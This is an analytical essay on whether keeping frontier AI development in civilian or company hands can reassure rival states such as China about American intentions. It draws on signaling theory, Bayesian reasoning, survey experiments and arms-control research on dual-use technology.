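# Does civilian control of frontier AI reassure rival states?

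## What would it mean for frontier AI to stay in civilian hands?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. The United States and China lead that work, and companies do most of it in both countries. Several American developers openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power could run the work itself, as the United States did when it built the atomic bomb. So far, neither the American nor the Chinese government has visibly done so.

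Even if a state AI program would alarm rivals, the lack of one doesn't show that a government has no wish to dominate other states. It can want dominance and still think that companies will get there faster. Leaving them alone then requires no sacrifice, so it isn't a costly signal (an act that would require too great a sacrifice for a state with other intentions to copy). Some people might still infer good intentions from commercial or civilian control, because they expect a state that wanted dominance to take over its AI developers and work in secret. That expectation has some support. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), an American government-led project would probably have the ultimate goal of reaching AGI before the country's adversaries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that other states may fear that a country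 with a national project would use its AI against them.

A rival would most need reassurance about a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep that position. It is far from clear that AI could give anyone such a lead. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the leading state would also have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear, which would be hard against a nuclear power. They argue that fear of such a lead could do damage anyway. A government that believed its country's survival was at stake might consider preventive war, an attack now to stop a rival from becoming too strong later.

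A state with good intentions can still alarm its rivals because of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so both arm. If an American developer secures its computers against Chinese spies, for example, Beijing also finds it harder to see what the developer is doing. Reassurance means persuading a rival that one does not intend to attack or dominate it. Patell and Guest list three things an adversary may be unsure of: whether AI can yield a decisive advantage at all, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten other countries' survival. Civilian control mainly affects the third, which concerns American intentions, and perhaps slightly the second, if a state program would move faster. It doesn't affect what is technically possible. But an adversary with real doubts on all three points may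 need only somewhat more confidence to stop short of war.

### Four things "civilian" can mean

People who call frontier AI civilian may be talking about who owns the developer, who decides what it builds and releases, who its customers are, or how much of the work is secret. Technologies that worry foreign militaries are often civilian by some of these criteria but not others.

Ownership is the easiest of these to check from abroad and probably the least informative. Patell and Guest note that defense contractors, rather than the government, make many American military systems. For example, private shareholders own Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35 fighter. That ownership is unlikely to reassure Chinese military planners.

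Civilian agencies can run highly secret programs. The US Energy Department is a civilian agency, and its laboratories design the country's nuclear warheads. The "Super Intelligence Force", a federal task force on AI, is a newer and more ambiguous case. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported in October that President Trump had chosen Clayton to lead it. Trump said the task force would reach out to consumers, religious organizations and AI companies, among others. Clayton is a civilian, but as director of national intelligence he also oversees the American intelligence agencies.

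A company can also lose control over release decisions without a change in ownership, as happened twice in June 2026. On June 26, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations vetted by the federal government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this restriction to pressure from the Trump administration. Earlier that month, the government had barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a new model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The Brennan Center (2026) described the ban as chaotic.

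Who the customers are is a separate question, since the same model can serve both a bank and an intelligence agency. Anthropic put its Claude models into classified government systems while also selling them to the public, and its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 was over which military uses it could refuse, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts.

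Private companies can also be secretive. Anthropic gave Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software, saying it could be dangerous in the wrong hands. A foreign intelligence analyst would see a powerful model restricted to selected users and would have to guess at the motive.

A rival that fears another state will gain a decisive strategic advantage mostly needs to know whether that state could obtain the best system for military use when it wanted to. That depends on who makes the decisions and on what is hidden. Ownership matters only as far as it affects those two factors. Of the three, outsiders can see only ownership, which is a problem for the claim that civilian control reassures rivals.

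"Civilian control" also has an older meaning, which is that elected civilians, rather than generals, command the armed forces. This protects a country from its own military but does much less to protect its enemies. Harry Truman, for example, was a civilian when he approved the use of the atomic bomb in 1945. An AI model that the Pentagon owned outright would still be under civilian control in this older sense. The claim that civilian control reassures rival states is about something narrower, the control of AI development by companies or non-military public bodies.

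### From ordinary company to classified program

The table sorts the possible arrangements by how much the state takes over, from a business with no special state ties to a program whose existence the state denies. In practice, one developer can fit two rows at once.

| Arrangement | Owner | Who decides what to build and release | Main customers | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Private investors | The company, within general law | Businesses and the public | Trade secrets |
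| Defense contractor | Private investors | The company and its military buyer, by contract | Armed forces, often alongside others | Classified work on some products |
| Soft nationalization | Private investors, perhaps with a state stake | The company, subject to state access and release controls | Public, business and government | Varies by model |
| Open government-run program | The state, or partners it directs | Officials, with published goals | Researchers and public agencies | Low for most work |
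| Classified government-run program | The state, or partners it directs | Officials, in secret | Military and intelligence agencies | Nearly total |

The threat to a rival does not necessarily grow steadily from the top of the table to the bottom. A secret bomber built by a contractor may worry a neighbor much more than a public science program does, even though the state owns the program and doesn't own the contractor.

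The Genesis Mission is the closest the United States has to the open kind of program. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 to combine AI, supercomputers and the national laboratories into one system for scientific research, and the Energy Department runs it. In the first round, the department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, in fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing. Participants include 142 universities, 157 companies and 16 national laboratories, and the White House puts federal commitments above $5 billion. *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (Huxiu, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports these figures and notes that the program is not an attempt to train a bigger chatbot. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that the department announced another $159 million in awards in October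 2026.

The program is civilian, published and not aimed at AGI. But American officials have compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, and Huxiu's headline calls it the Manhattan of the AI age. Openness evidently doesn't prevent that comparison, particularly when the program's own government makes it first.

In November 2024, a congressional commission recommended an AGI program like the Manhattan Project. A writer at the national-security site Lawfare preferred the broader Apollo program as a model. Although Apollo was public and the Manhattan Project secret, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes both as efforts largely to gain or display dominance over other nations, each costing about half a percent of GDP in its peak years. It also suggests that softer forms of government involvement could differ in who leads them and whether they aim mainly at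 military dominance.

A classified program poses a further problem for the claim, because a rival might not know it existed. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive technologies through Special Access Programs, which restrict information more tightly than ordinary classification does. Patell and Guest explain that the defense secretary can waive normal reporting for some of these programs and inform only the leaders of the relevant congressional committees and a few of their staff. If most of Congress can be unaware of a program, a foreign government that sees only companies developing frontier AI cannot rule out a secret government effort.

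### Soft nationalization

Soft nationalization falls between the contractor and the state program. The state gains increasing authority over privately owned AI developers through contracts, reporting duties, access rights and release controls. The idea began as a response to predictions that the US government would one day absorb the AI companies into a new Manhattan Project.

An outright takeover would be difficult. Some of the owners are companies worth more than a trillion dollars that have tied frontier models closely to the rest of their business, so a seizure would bring huge losses and a long legal fight. American policymakers also tend to credit private competition for the country's lead in AI. The government may also have little need for a takeover. It could place permanent liaisons inside a company, require approval before large training runs, or demand security clearances for key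 engineers. It could also take a "golden share", which carries a veto over major decisions and lets the other shareholders keep their holdings.

This is why it helps to distinguish ownership from control. National-security officials care most about a few uses of AI, such as cyber operations and weapons development, and about keeping the technology from rivals. They could control those closely while the company kept running its consumer products much as before. Ownership without control is also possible. In June 2026 Trump spoke warmly of a partnership with the AI companies, which Lichtenberg (2026) read as openness to partial public ownership in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. A month later, Moon (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a 5% stake for American sovereign funds, in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US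 government*. A 5% holding with ordinary votes would bring in money but give the government very little say. A veto over releases would give it much more power, even if it owned no shares.

The Cairo Review predicts that American government control of frontier AI will grow in stages. The government first seeks visibility through reporting duties, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. It then requires its permission for some training runs and releases. The third stage is operational integration, which involves classified development work, reliance on defense purchases and secure facilities for certain models. Full nationalization becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis strikes. The first stage began in 2023, when President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results with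 the government.

Analysts disagree about how far things have gone since then. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary route for companies to give the government early access to new models. According to an analysis at Just Security, a law and policy site, the order creates no mandatory licensing, and courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose it without a statute. The administration reportedly finished the resulting framework in August and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

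The Center for American Progress seems to describe practice more accurately, since the government had already shaped two major releases in June without a licensing law. The legal point still matters, because a court or a later president can more easily undo power that has no statute behind it. But a rival state has little reason to wait for the legal question to be settled, and will probably judge by what the companies did when the government pressured them.

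The administration describes the relationship as cooperation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the September 2026 launch of another executive order and an accord with the industry. That approach may appeal to investors, but from abroad a company that partners with the state can look less independent than one the state only regulates.

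The term "soft nationalization" can mislead, since banks and drug makers live with inspections and licenses and few people would call them half-nationalized. A safety test or a single contract is normal business between a government and an industry. The term fits better once officials can stop a release or direct a company's capacity to their own needs. The obstacles to a full takeover, however, may hold only while Washington treats AI as one industry among many. A government convinced that superintelligence was close might override them, or settle for an arrangement that differed from ownership only on paper. If so, private ownership today is weak evidence of who would be in charge at the moment a rival fears most.

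Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* argues that merging the Western developers into one project would also integrate them more closely with the US government. The merger's effect on the race with China is unclear, because either country might speed up in response.

China's government starts with more authority over its companies. The Cairo Review lists security reviews, registration of models, state purchasing, allocation of computing power and the Communist Party's channels into firms, and calls the result "state steering". Beijing has little reason to seize companies it can already direct, and if it did, it could lose the engineers and commercial drive that made them useful. The Wire China found no signs that China was investing heavily in a Manhattan Project-type effort to build AGI.

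Both leading states, then, intervene in their frontier developers' affairs, though neither has openly taken them over. Does this partial civilian control give a rival good reason to believe a state is not seeking dominance? If it does, do defense partnerships undo that reassurance?

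## When can the choice of who runs a program reveal a state's intentions?

A rival can learn about a state's intentions from civilian control only if a government seeking dominance would have been less likely to choose it. Research on how states persuade each other deals mostly with armies, missiles and treaties, but it also depends on comparing what a state did with what a government with worse intentions would have done.

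### Why rivals believe some acts more than words

A sensible rival discounts a government's promises of good behavior, because an aggressive government has at least as much reason as a benign one to call itself peaceful. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways for leaders to signal their intentions more credibly. They can sink costs, by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops. Or they can tie their own hands, by making sure they will suffer later if they break their word, usually because the public at home would punish them.

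In *International Institutions*, Martin (2010) credits this analysis with separating signaling from commitment, which scholars had often confused. A government can sink costs to reveal what it already wants, or tie its hands to change what it will want to do later. Civilian control might do either. It might show that a government is in no hurry to dominate anyone, or it might let a commercial industry grow so valuable that turning it over to the military would be too damaging.

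The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Signals get their meaning from convention, as a diplomatic note does, and a dishonest government can send them as easily as an honest one. Indices are acts or facts that observers believe reflect a state's real capabilities or intentions, so they seem hard to fake. A White House speech about AI for the good of humanity is a signal, while the facts about who employs the engineers and who can give them orders look more like an index. But a government that knows its rivals treat civilian control as an index has a reason to keep up the appearance of civilian control.

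Who builds a country's AI is largely a domestic matter, but domestic choices can affect how foreigners judge a leader. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue that these choices may matter as much as past foreign policy. In the mid-1980s, for instance, Mikhail Gorbachev released dissidents from internal exile and made it easier for Soviet Jews to emigrate, and Western governments came to trust Soviet intentions more. These decisions were informative because a Soviet hard-liner would probably have made neither. Private ownership of American AI companies is much weaker evidence of American intentions, because American governments of every kind leave most industries in private hands. Private ownership would reveal more about a government that usually ran its strategic industries itself.

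### Risks that only a benign state would take

Fearon's models concern a state that wants its rival to believe it will fight. Andrew Kydd did much of the work on the opposite problem, reassurance. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) explains Kydd's model clearly. Two states each know their own intentions but not the other's. A benign state would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit it, and a hostile state would rather exploit it. Both types lose equally if exploited. The two states meet twice, and the first meeting can matter less or more than the second.

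If very little is at stake in the first meeting, a hostile state will often cooperate too, to lull its partner before a later, more important one. If a great deal is at stake, even a benign state won't risk cooperating. There is a range between these extremes in which a benign state will take the risk and a hostile one will exploit its partner instead, so cooperation reveals good intentions. In Kydd's model this range exists however little the two sides trust each other at the start, although it narrows as trust falls.

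For frontier AI, the first meeting is roughly the present, and the second is the point at which AGI might give someone a decisive strategic advantage. Whether civilian control reveals a state's intentions depends on how much an aggressive government gives up today by leaving the models in company hands. It may give up very little, since it can buy access now and take over later. Civilian control would then fall at the low end of Kydd's range, where hostile states cooperate as well.

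A government's decision to leave its AI developers alone would be better evidence of its intentions the more tempted it was to take them over. If it believed that a takeover would bring a decisive lead and still held back, a rival could reasonably conclude a good deal about its intentions. But this is also when a benign government would be most afraid to hold back, because it couldn't be sure that its rival was doing the same.

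### What civilian control costs a government

Quek (2020) points out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that Fearon's two kinds of cost differ both in timing and in whether they depend on the government's later actions. A government incurs sunk costs immediately, whatever it does afterwards, but incurs tied-hands costs later and only if it breaks its word. Combining these two differences in every possible way gives four kinds of cost.

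Quek calls the additions installment costs and reducible costs. When the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost. A government pays for them up front but recovers some of the cost if it carries out its threat to fight, because it then loses fewer people. When the government wants to reassure instead of threaten, it recovers the cost by keeping the peace.

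| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Does later conduct matter? | Closest counterpart in civilian control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Time already lost, if companies are slower; secrets already out |
| Installment | Later | No | Further delay and openness while companies stay in charge |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: it pays only if it breaks its word | Investors, foreign customers and staff who would leave if the work turned military |
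| Reducible | Now | Yes: it recovers the cost if it keeps its word | Few natural examples; perhaps commercial data centers in other countries |

Civilian control sacrifices speed only if the state could have gone faster without it. The loss of secrecy is more certain. Companies that sell their models worldwide and hire from abroad reveal more than a sealed laboratory would, and no government can take back what researchers have already published. But most of the loss of speed and secrecy lies in the future, and the government can stop accepting it at any time. Quek warns that a rival will discount installment costs, which a sender bears over time, if the sender might stop bearing them. Washington's sudden restrictions on two companies' models in June 2026 suggest that civilian control is highly vulnerable to this problem.

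The commercial losses look more promising. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, an article in the *British Journal of Political Science*, models what happens when businesses under strong competitive pressure make expensive adjustments because they expect two countries to cooperate. It concludes that well-meaning leaders can then reveal their intentions simply by announcing them. American AI companies have made roughly this kind of adjustment if they have built data centers in the hope of selling worldwide. A military takeover could drive away foreign customers, along with engineers who object to weapons work.

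The size of the loss is hard to judge, because some investors would welcome defense revenue and some customers would have no better alternative. The loss would also fall mainly on shareholders and employees, not on the officials who ordered the takeover. That matters if *Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States, is right that foreign governments believe a reassuring signal when the leaders who send it put their own political position at risk. An American president who leaves AI to the companies takes little such risk, and would probably take more by seizing them.

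Quek also tested how people respond to the four kinds of cost, in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war over a piece of territory, and that the threat had cost X nothing, a little or a lot. They then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry it out. With sunk costs, the average rating was 3.42 for no cost, 2.99 for a low cost and 4.27 for a high cost. Tied hands produced a similar pattern. Installment costs had the weakest effect, and even a high cost did not clearly raise the rating (4.35, against 4.00 for no cost). Only reducible costs raised the rating at both levels, from 3.11 for no cost to 4.04 for a low cost and 4.95 for a high cost.

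These results concern threats, and ordinary Americans may not judge threats as a foreign ministry would. Still, the results are discouraging for civilian control. Its costs to the government are probably modest, and many are installment costs. Civilian control mostly lacks the one kind of cost that persuaded people even in small amounts.

### How far should a rival change its mind?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes it possible to put rough numbers on this. It uses odds, so a belief of 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and a belief of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. For a rival that sees civilian control, the rule is:

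*posterior odds of benign intent = prior odds × P(civilian | benign) ÷ P(civilian | aggressive)*

The prior odds are what the rival believed before the choice, and the posterior odds are what it should believe afterwards. P(civilian | benign) is the probability that a benign government would choose civilian control, and P(civilian | aggressive) is the probability that an aggressive one would. Only the ratio of these two probabilities matters, so a choice that nearly every benign government would make is still poor evidence if nearly every aggressive government would make it too.

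The numbers in the next table are illustrative, not estimates. In every row, the rival initially thinks benign and aggressive intent are equally likely.

| What the rival sees | Probability if benign | Probability if aggressive | Belief in benign intent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian control | 0.9 | 0.7 | about 56% |
| A classified program | 0.1 | 0.3 | 25% |
| Civilian control, when companies are the fastest route for everyone | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
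| Apparent civilian control, when half of all classified programs stay hidden | 0.95 | 0.85 | about 53% |

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, civilian control raises the rival's belief in benign intent by only about 6 points, while discovering a classified program lowers it by 25 points. A government can therefore lose far more trust by abandoning civilian control than it gains by keeping it. In this example, the rival already thought civilian control was 80% likely, so seeing it changes the rival's belief less than discovering a classified program does.

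The small gain disappears if private companies are also the fastest route to AGI for an aggressive state. Such a state would then leave them alone as often as a benign state would, so the rival's estimate should stay at 50%. If companies were much faster than any government program, civilian control might even be slightly bad news, because the governments most eager to reach AGI quickly would be the most likely to choose it. How much civilian control reassures a rival therefore depends largely on whether officials think a government program could reach AGI before their own companies do.

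The chance of a hidden program weakens the evidence further. If half of all classified programs escape detection, the illustrative gain shrinks from 6 points to 3. (The rival must also be able to tell civilian work from military work, which is a separate difficulty.)

The starting point also matters, because a government with only 20% confidence in American intentions would rise to about 24% on seeing civilian control. It also can't count each further year of civilian control as new evidence and multiply the odds again. If nothing has changed, an aggressive government that had reason to leave the companies alone last year has the same reason this year. Another year adds evidence only if a takeover has become more tempting.

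### What changes when the prize is decisive

Patell and Guest argue that the prospect of a decisive strategic advantage makes reassurance harder in two ways. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a rival sees how the United States behaves while other countries can still resist it, but needs to know how it would behave once they couldn't. Costs that look large today may also seem trivial to a country that AI has made enormously richer. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions change. Elections bring in new leaders, and those who stay may grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

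They then use a simple game to ask which costly signals could still work. The leading state, which may be restrained or aggressive, sends a signal. Its rival then decides whether to launch a preventive war, in which each side would lose *c*. If there is no war, the leading state gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. An aggressive leading state would gain *V*<sub>D</sub> by using it, and the rival would lose *V*<sub>B</sub>, which is more than *c*.

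Sunk costs can't reveal a leader's intentions in this game. Both kinds of leader want to avoid the war, but the aggressive one wants to avoid it more, since it would lose its chance of dominance as well as suffer the damage. It will therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained leader would accept. Installment costs can't reveal intentions either, for the same reason.

Tied hands can work only if the penalty for exploiting the advantage is at least as large as *V*<sub>D</sub>. The rival still doesn't find out which kind of leader it faces, but it knows that neither kind would gain by attacking. Losing customers and investors seems far too small a penalty. A government in a position to dominate the world might not care much about its export revenue, and other states would have little leverage left to punish it. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would want to punish a president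 for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. They think there would be some reputational penalty, but one too small to rely on.

This result looks very different from Kydd's because of timing. Kydd's hostile state gives up a chance to exploit its partner when it cooperates in the first round. Patell and Guest's aggressive leader pays a fee and waits, without giving up anything it wants.

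Whether civilian control reveals a state's intentions depends on whether companies are as fast as the state would be. If they are, an aggressive government loses nothing by waiting, and Patell and Guest's pessimism fully applies. If companies are slower, an aggressive government that leaves them in charge gives up some of its chance of winning. This hurts it more than it would hurt a benign government, which has no use for dominance. As an illustration, if a state program would have a 60% chance of gaining a decisive lead and the companies a 50% chance, an aggressive government that left the companies in charge would give up a tenth of the value it places on dominance. A loss of that size could make civilian control a serious signal.

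But an aggressive government would also consider how its rivals would react to a takeover. In the same example, if a takeover created a one-in-six risk that rivals would attack and destroy the state program, that risk would cancel the whole advantage in speed, even before counting the damage of the war. The government would then keep its companies civilian out of prudence. The more readily rivals would attack a government-run AGI program, the more reason an aggressive state has to avoid one, and the less its rivals can infer about its intentions from civilian control.

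In Patell and Guest's model, type shift can lead to war even if a rival is sure of the leader's good intentions today. The rival will go to war if the probability that those intentions turn bad exceeds *c* ÷ *V*<sub>B</sub>, the harm it would suffer from war divided by the harm it would suffer from subjugation. If war would be 12% as bad for the rival as losing its independence, it will go to war when that probability is above 12%. An American president can be elected only twice, and a foreign government might well think there is more than a 12% chance that the next one will have bad intentions.

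Civilian control might help a little here, provided the companies were independent of the government. A new president who wanted to use AI for conquest would need the cooperation of executives and engineers who could refuse, though company leaders can change their minds too. A company that must obey the government offers no such protection, so soft nationalization weakens this argument in particular.

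### Why partial reassurance may be enough

Patell and Guest leave open the possibility that reassurance could work. Their bleakest results assume a rival that is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage. A real government would be less sure, so a little more confidence in American restraint might be enough to keep it from war. It may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case that restraint has to last only until then.

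A rough calculation shows how much the uncertainty matters. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can yield a decisive advantage, a 40% chance that the United States would gain it if so, and a 50% chance that an American government would then use it aggressively. Multiplying the three gives a 10% chance of subjugation. If the rival would go to war only when that chance exceeds 12%, it stays at peace.

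With the probabilities used earlier, a rival that sees civilian control lowers its estimate of the danger to about 9%. If it discovers a classified program, its estimate rises to 15%, above the level at which it would go to war, even without counting any extra speed the program might bring. If the rival were instead certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, its estimate would start at 50% and fall only to 44%, so civilian control would make no practical difference.

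The reply seems right, but it supports a fairly modest claim about civilian control. When a rival is uncertain and not yet close to war, civilian control adds a small margin of safety, and giving it up in secret could eliminate that margin. Civilian control can't do much to reassure a rival that already expects to lose everything. Patell and Guest propose combining several measures rather than relying on one, including closer oversight of the Pentagon's special access programs.

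### Do people respond to reassurance?

All of this assumes that governments revise their beliefs sensibly. Yoder and Haynes tested the assumption by having 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play Kydd's game for money at Purdue University, which produced 8,046 observations. In the second round, a benign player earned $1 if both players cooperated and 67 cents for exploiting a cooperative partner. A hostile player earned 67 cents for mutual cooperation and $1 for exploitation. A player whose cooperation was not returned earned nothing. First-round payments ranged from one-fifth of these amounts to double, and players knew only the odds that their partner was benign, which were one in three, one in two or two in three.

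The players responded to signals in the direction that Kydd's model predicts. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when the first round was worth least and nearly 85% when it was worth most, so players placed more trust in a partner who had cooperated when the stakes were high. The low-stakes share is close to the 56% in the illustrative example of civilian control, where a hostile player likewise gives up little by acting friendly.

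Trust was harder to build than the model implies, however. Across all levels of initial trust, pairs of benign players both cooperated in the second round just over 40% of the time at best, and even with high initial trust the figure peaked at 54%. When initial trust was low, 60% to 80% of benign pairs ended up in needless conflict, even at mid-range stakes, where reassurance should work well. Many of the players who held back at the start also learned more slowly. After they saw a partner cooperate, their trust rose by about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 among players who had cooperated themselves.

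The laboratory subjects were students playing for a dollar, and experienced foreign ministry officials might reason better. Officials also have much more to lose by trusting the wrong country. If the laboratory results carry over at all, they suggest that reassurance works poorly when stakes and initial trust are both low, as they probably are for Beijing when it considers civilian control of American AI.

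A state's promise of restraint might be more binding if the state fears that breaking it would damage its credibility. *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei, 2025) tested whether breaking a commitment to peace does such damage, using a preregistered survey experiment in the United States about a hypothetical scenario of military buildups by China and Japan. The paper reports that breaking a commitment made later commitments less believable, particularly when the country that broke it was a rival.

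If Chinese officials react as these Americans did, the United States would lose much of their trust by promising to keep frontier AI civilian and then militarizing it. That is some reason to believe such a promise, at least while Washington still needs Beijing's trust on other matters. But a government that has left its companies alone without promising to continue would not break a promise by militarizing their AI. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether voters at home would also punish a broken promise.

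Prior beliefs also affect how people interpret signals. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with Americans about the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. The people who needed reassurance least changed their minds most in response to costly signals, and the signals widened differences of opinion that they should have narrowed.

Under Bayes' rule, people who start from different beliefs normally update in the same direction if they agree on what the evidence means, but officials may disagree about what private ownership means. An official who already regards American companies as arms of the state will think an aggressive America just as likely as a benign one to leave them in private hands, and so will learn nothing from private ownership. A less suspicious colleague may find it mildly comforting. If the American results hold in Beijing, civilian control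 would probably do least to reassure the officials who are most worried about American AI.

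## Can a rival tell civilian AI from military AI?

Civilian control can reassure a rival only if the rival can recognize it, which is hard when civilian and military work use the same technology. The Allies had this problem in Germany after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles restricted German arms production, and Allied inspectors had orders to separate general-purpose machinery from machinery made for war, such as lathes for artillery. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) recounts that many of the country's 7,000 factories could make both military and commercial goods, and that one firm made artillery under cover of railway work.

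### What makes a technology hard to read

Nearly all technology has some civilian and some military use, so calling AI "dual-use" isn't very informative. Vaynman and Volpe instead compare technologies on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

How easily a rival can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one depends on whether they look different, whether engineers develop them and users deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. Warships are easy to distinguish from merchant ships. They have large guns and heavy armor, and shipyards build them by specialized methods, so nobody can quickly turn a merchant ship into a battleship. Many military drones, however, look just like commercial ones.

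Integration depends on how many uses a technology has and how cheaply people can add more. It can differ between military and civilian uses. Armies, for example, use artillery for many purposes, while civilians use it mainly to control avalanches. Integration matters because it determines what an inspector would learn by accident. Inspecting a nuclear power plant reveals little about the country's tanks or aircraft, but inspecting a drone factory may reveal the weak points of many other military drones, along with trade secrets that foreign competitors want.

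The two properties combine as follows:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Cheating is easy to detect and inspections expose little (long-range missiles since 1970) | Cheating is easy to detect but inspections expose a lot, so states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspectors (warships, aircraft) |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Cheating is hard to detect, but states can tolerate intrusive inspections (nuclear technology) | Cheating is hard to detect, and the inspections needed to catch it would expose too much (cyber weapons, recent drones) |

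Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and many uses a "dead zone" for arms control. They tested the idea on 24 weapons technologies, splitting some into periods for a total of 29 cases. Five cases fell in the dead zone. States reached no agreement in four of them, and in the fifth they banned biological weapons without any means of verifying the ban. Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 of the 29 cases strongly support their theory.

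The pattern is suggestive, but they coded the cases themselves and mostly had to choose between "high" and "low". There are also only five cases, and for one of them, motor vehicles, they record no attempt at an agreement, so it's hard to blame the technology for the lack of one.

A technology can also move from one box of the table to another. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted extensive inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, the Soviets were putting their missiles in hardened silos, while their space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites with a lot of visible equipment. American intelligence could then easily tell them apart. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries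 agreed to limit their missiles. The change came mainly from how the Soviets built and deployed their missiles and space rockets, so governments can have some influence over how easily rivals can tell their civilian work from military work.

Some technologies give a peaceful state an easy way to show its motives. A country that wants nuclear power can choose light-water reactors and import the fuel, which gives it electricity without a convenient route to a bomb. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a narrow system, such as one that only drives cars. A government that funded only narrow civilian systems would reveal a good deal about its motives. Frontier developers instead market their models for the range of tasks the models can do.

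Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to land in the dead zone. Any sign of a military purpose would probably be hidden in the software, and a government that let foreigners inspect it might also reveal how its other military and commercial systems work. Their online appendix codes semiconductors and high-performance computers the same way, as widely used and hard to separate into military and civilian uses. They left such technologies out of the main test because they aren't weapons in themselves and states have had little to gain from limiting them. They are therefore extrapolating from weapons to AI, though their reasoning seems sound.

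The theory is about treaties, and a government could try to reassure a rival without one. But the rival would still need much the same information, because it would have to know whether supposedly civilian work was really civilian.

### One model, from data center to intelligence agency

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies the idea of distinguishability to foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Hickey, then an analyst at OpenAI, examined a model's inputs, capabilities, uses, and deployment. These four factors are easiest to understand by following an imaginary model through its life and asking what a foreign intelligence service could observe at each step.

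Satellites can photograph a large data center, and its power use, water supply and heat may suggest that someone is training a frontier model there, but these signs don't show what the model is for. Hickey rates the distinguishability of military and civilian AI as low to medium for computing power, low for data and very low for algorithms. The chips offer some clues, since battlefield equipment needs to be durable and secure more than fast and so tends to use older designs. But intelligence analysis and weapons research can run on the same chips as a commercial chatbot.

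A rival would learn little from a photograph of a data center that looks commercial, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a new data center belongs to a secret military program. If 95% of commercial sites and 90% of military ones would look like the one in the photograph, the rival should lower its estimate to about 29%. Looking at a ship would be much more informative. If the rival had the same initial suspicion about a vessel, and only 5% of warships could pass for merchant ships, seeing that it looked like a merchant ship should lower the estimate to about 2%.

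Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They fit in a relatively small file, which an engineer could copy to a classified network without anyone outside noticing.

Once the company releases the model as a public chatbot, foreign analysts can test how well it writes code or plans an operation. This is probably when they learn most about the model, but they mostly learn what it can do, and a capable general model can do things that are useful to almost everyone. For example, a company planning its next five years and a military commander planning a campaign both want help with strategy. As models become more general, their abilities therefore reveal less about their developers' intentions. The analysts also can't test versions that the company hasn't released, including any without the public version's safeguards.

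An outsider would probably not see an intelligence agency turn a commercial model into an intelligence tool. Hickey gives the example of a customer-support model repurposed for intelligence analysis. The agency would fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialized set of data, such as satellite images and sensor readings. Fine-tuning takes far less data and money than the original training, so there may be no new building to photograph. The specialized data would reveal the model's purpose, but the agency would keep that data secret.

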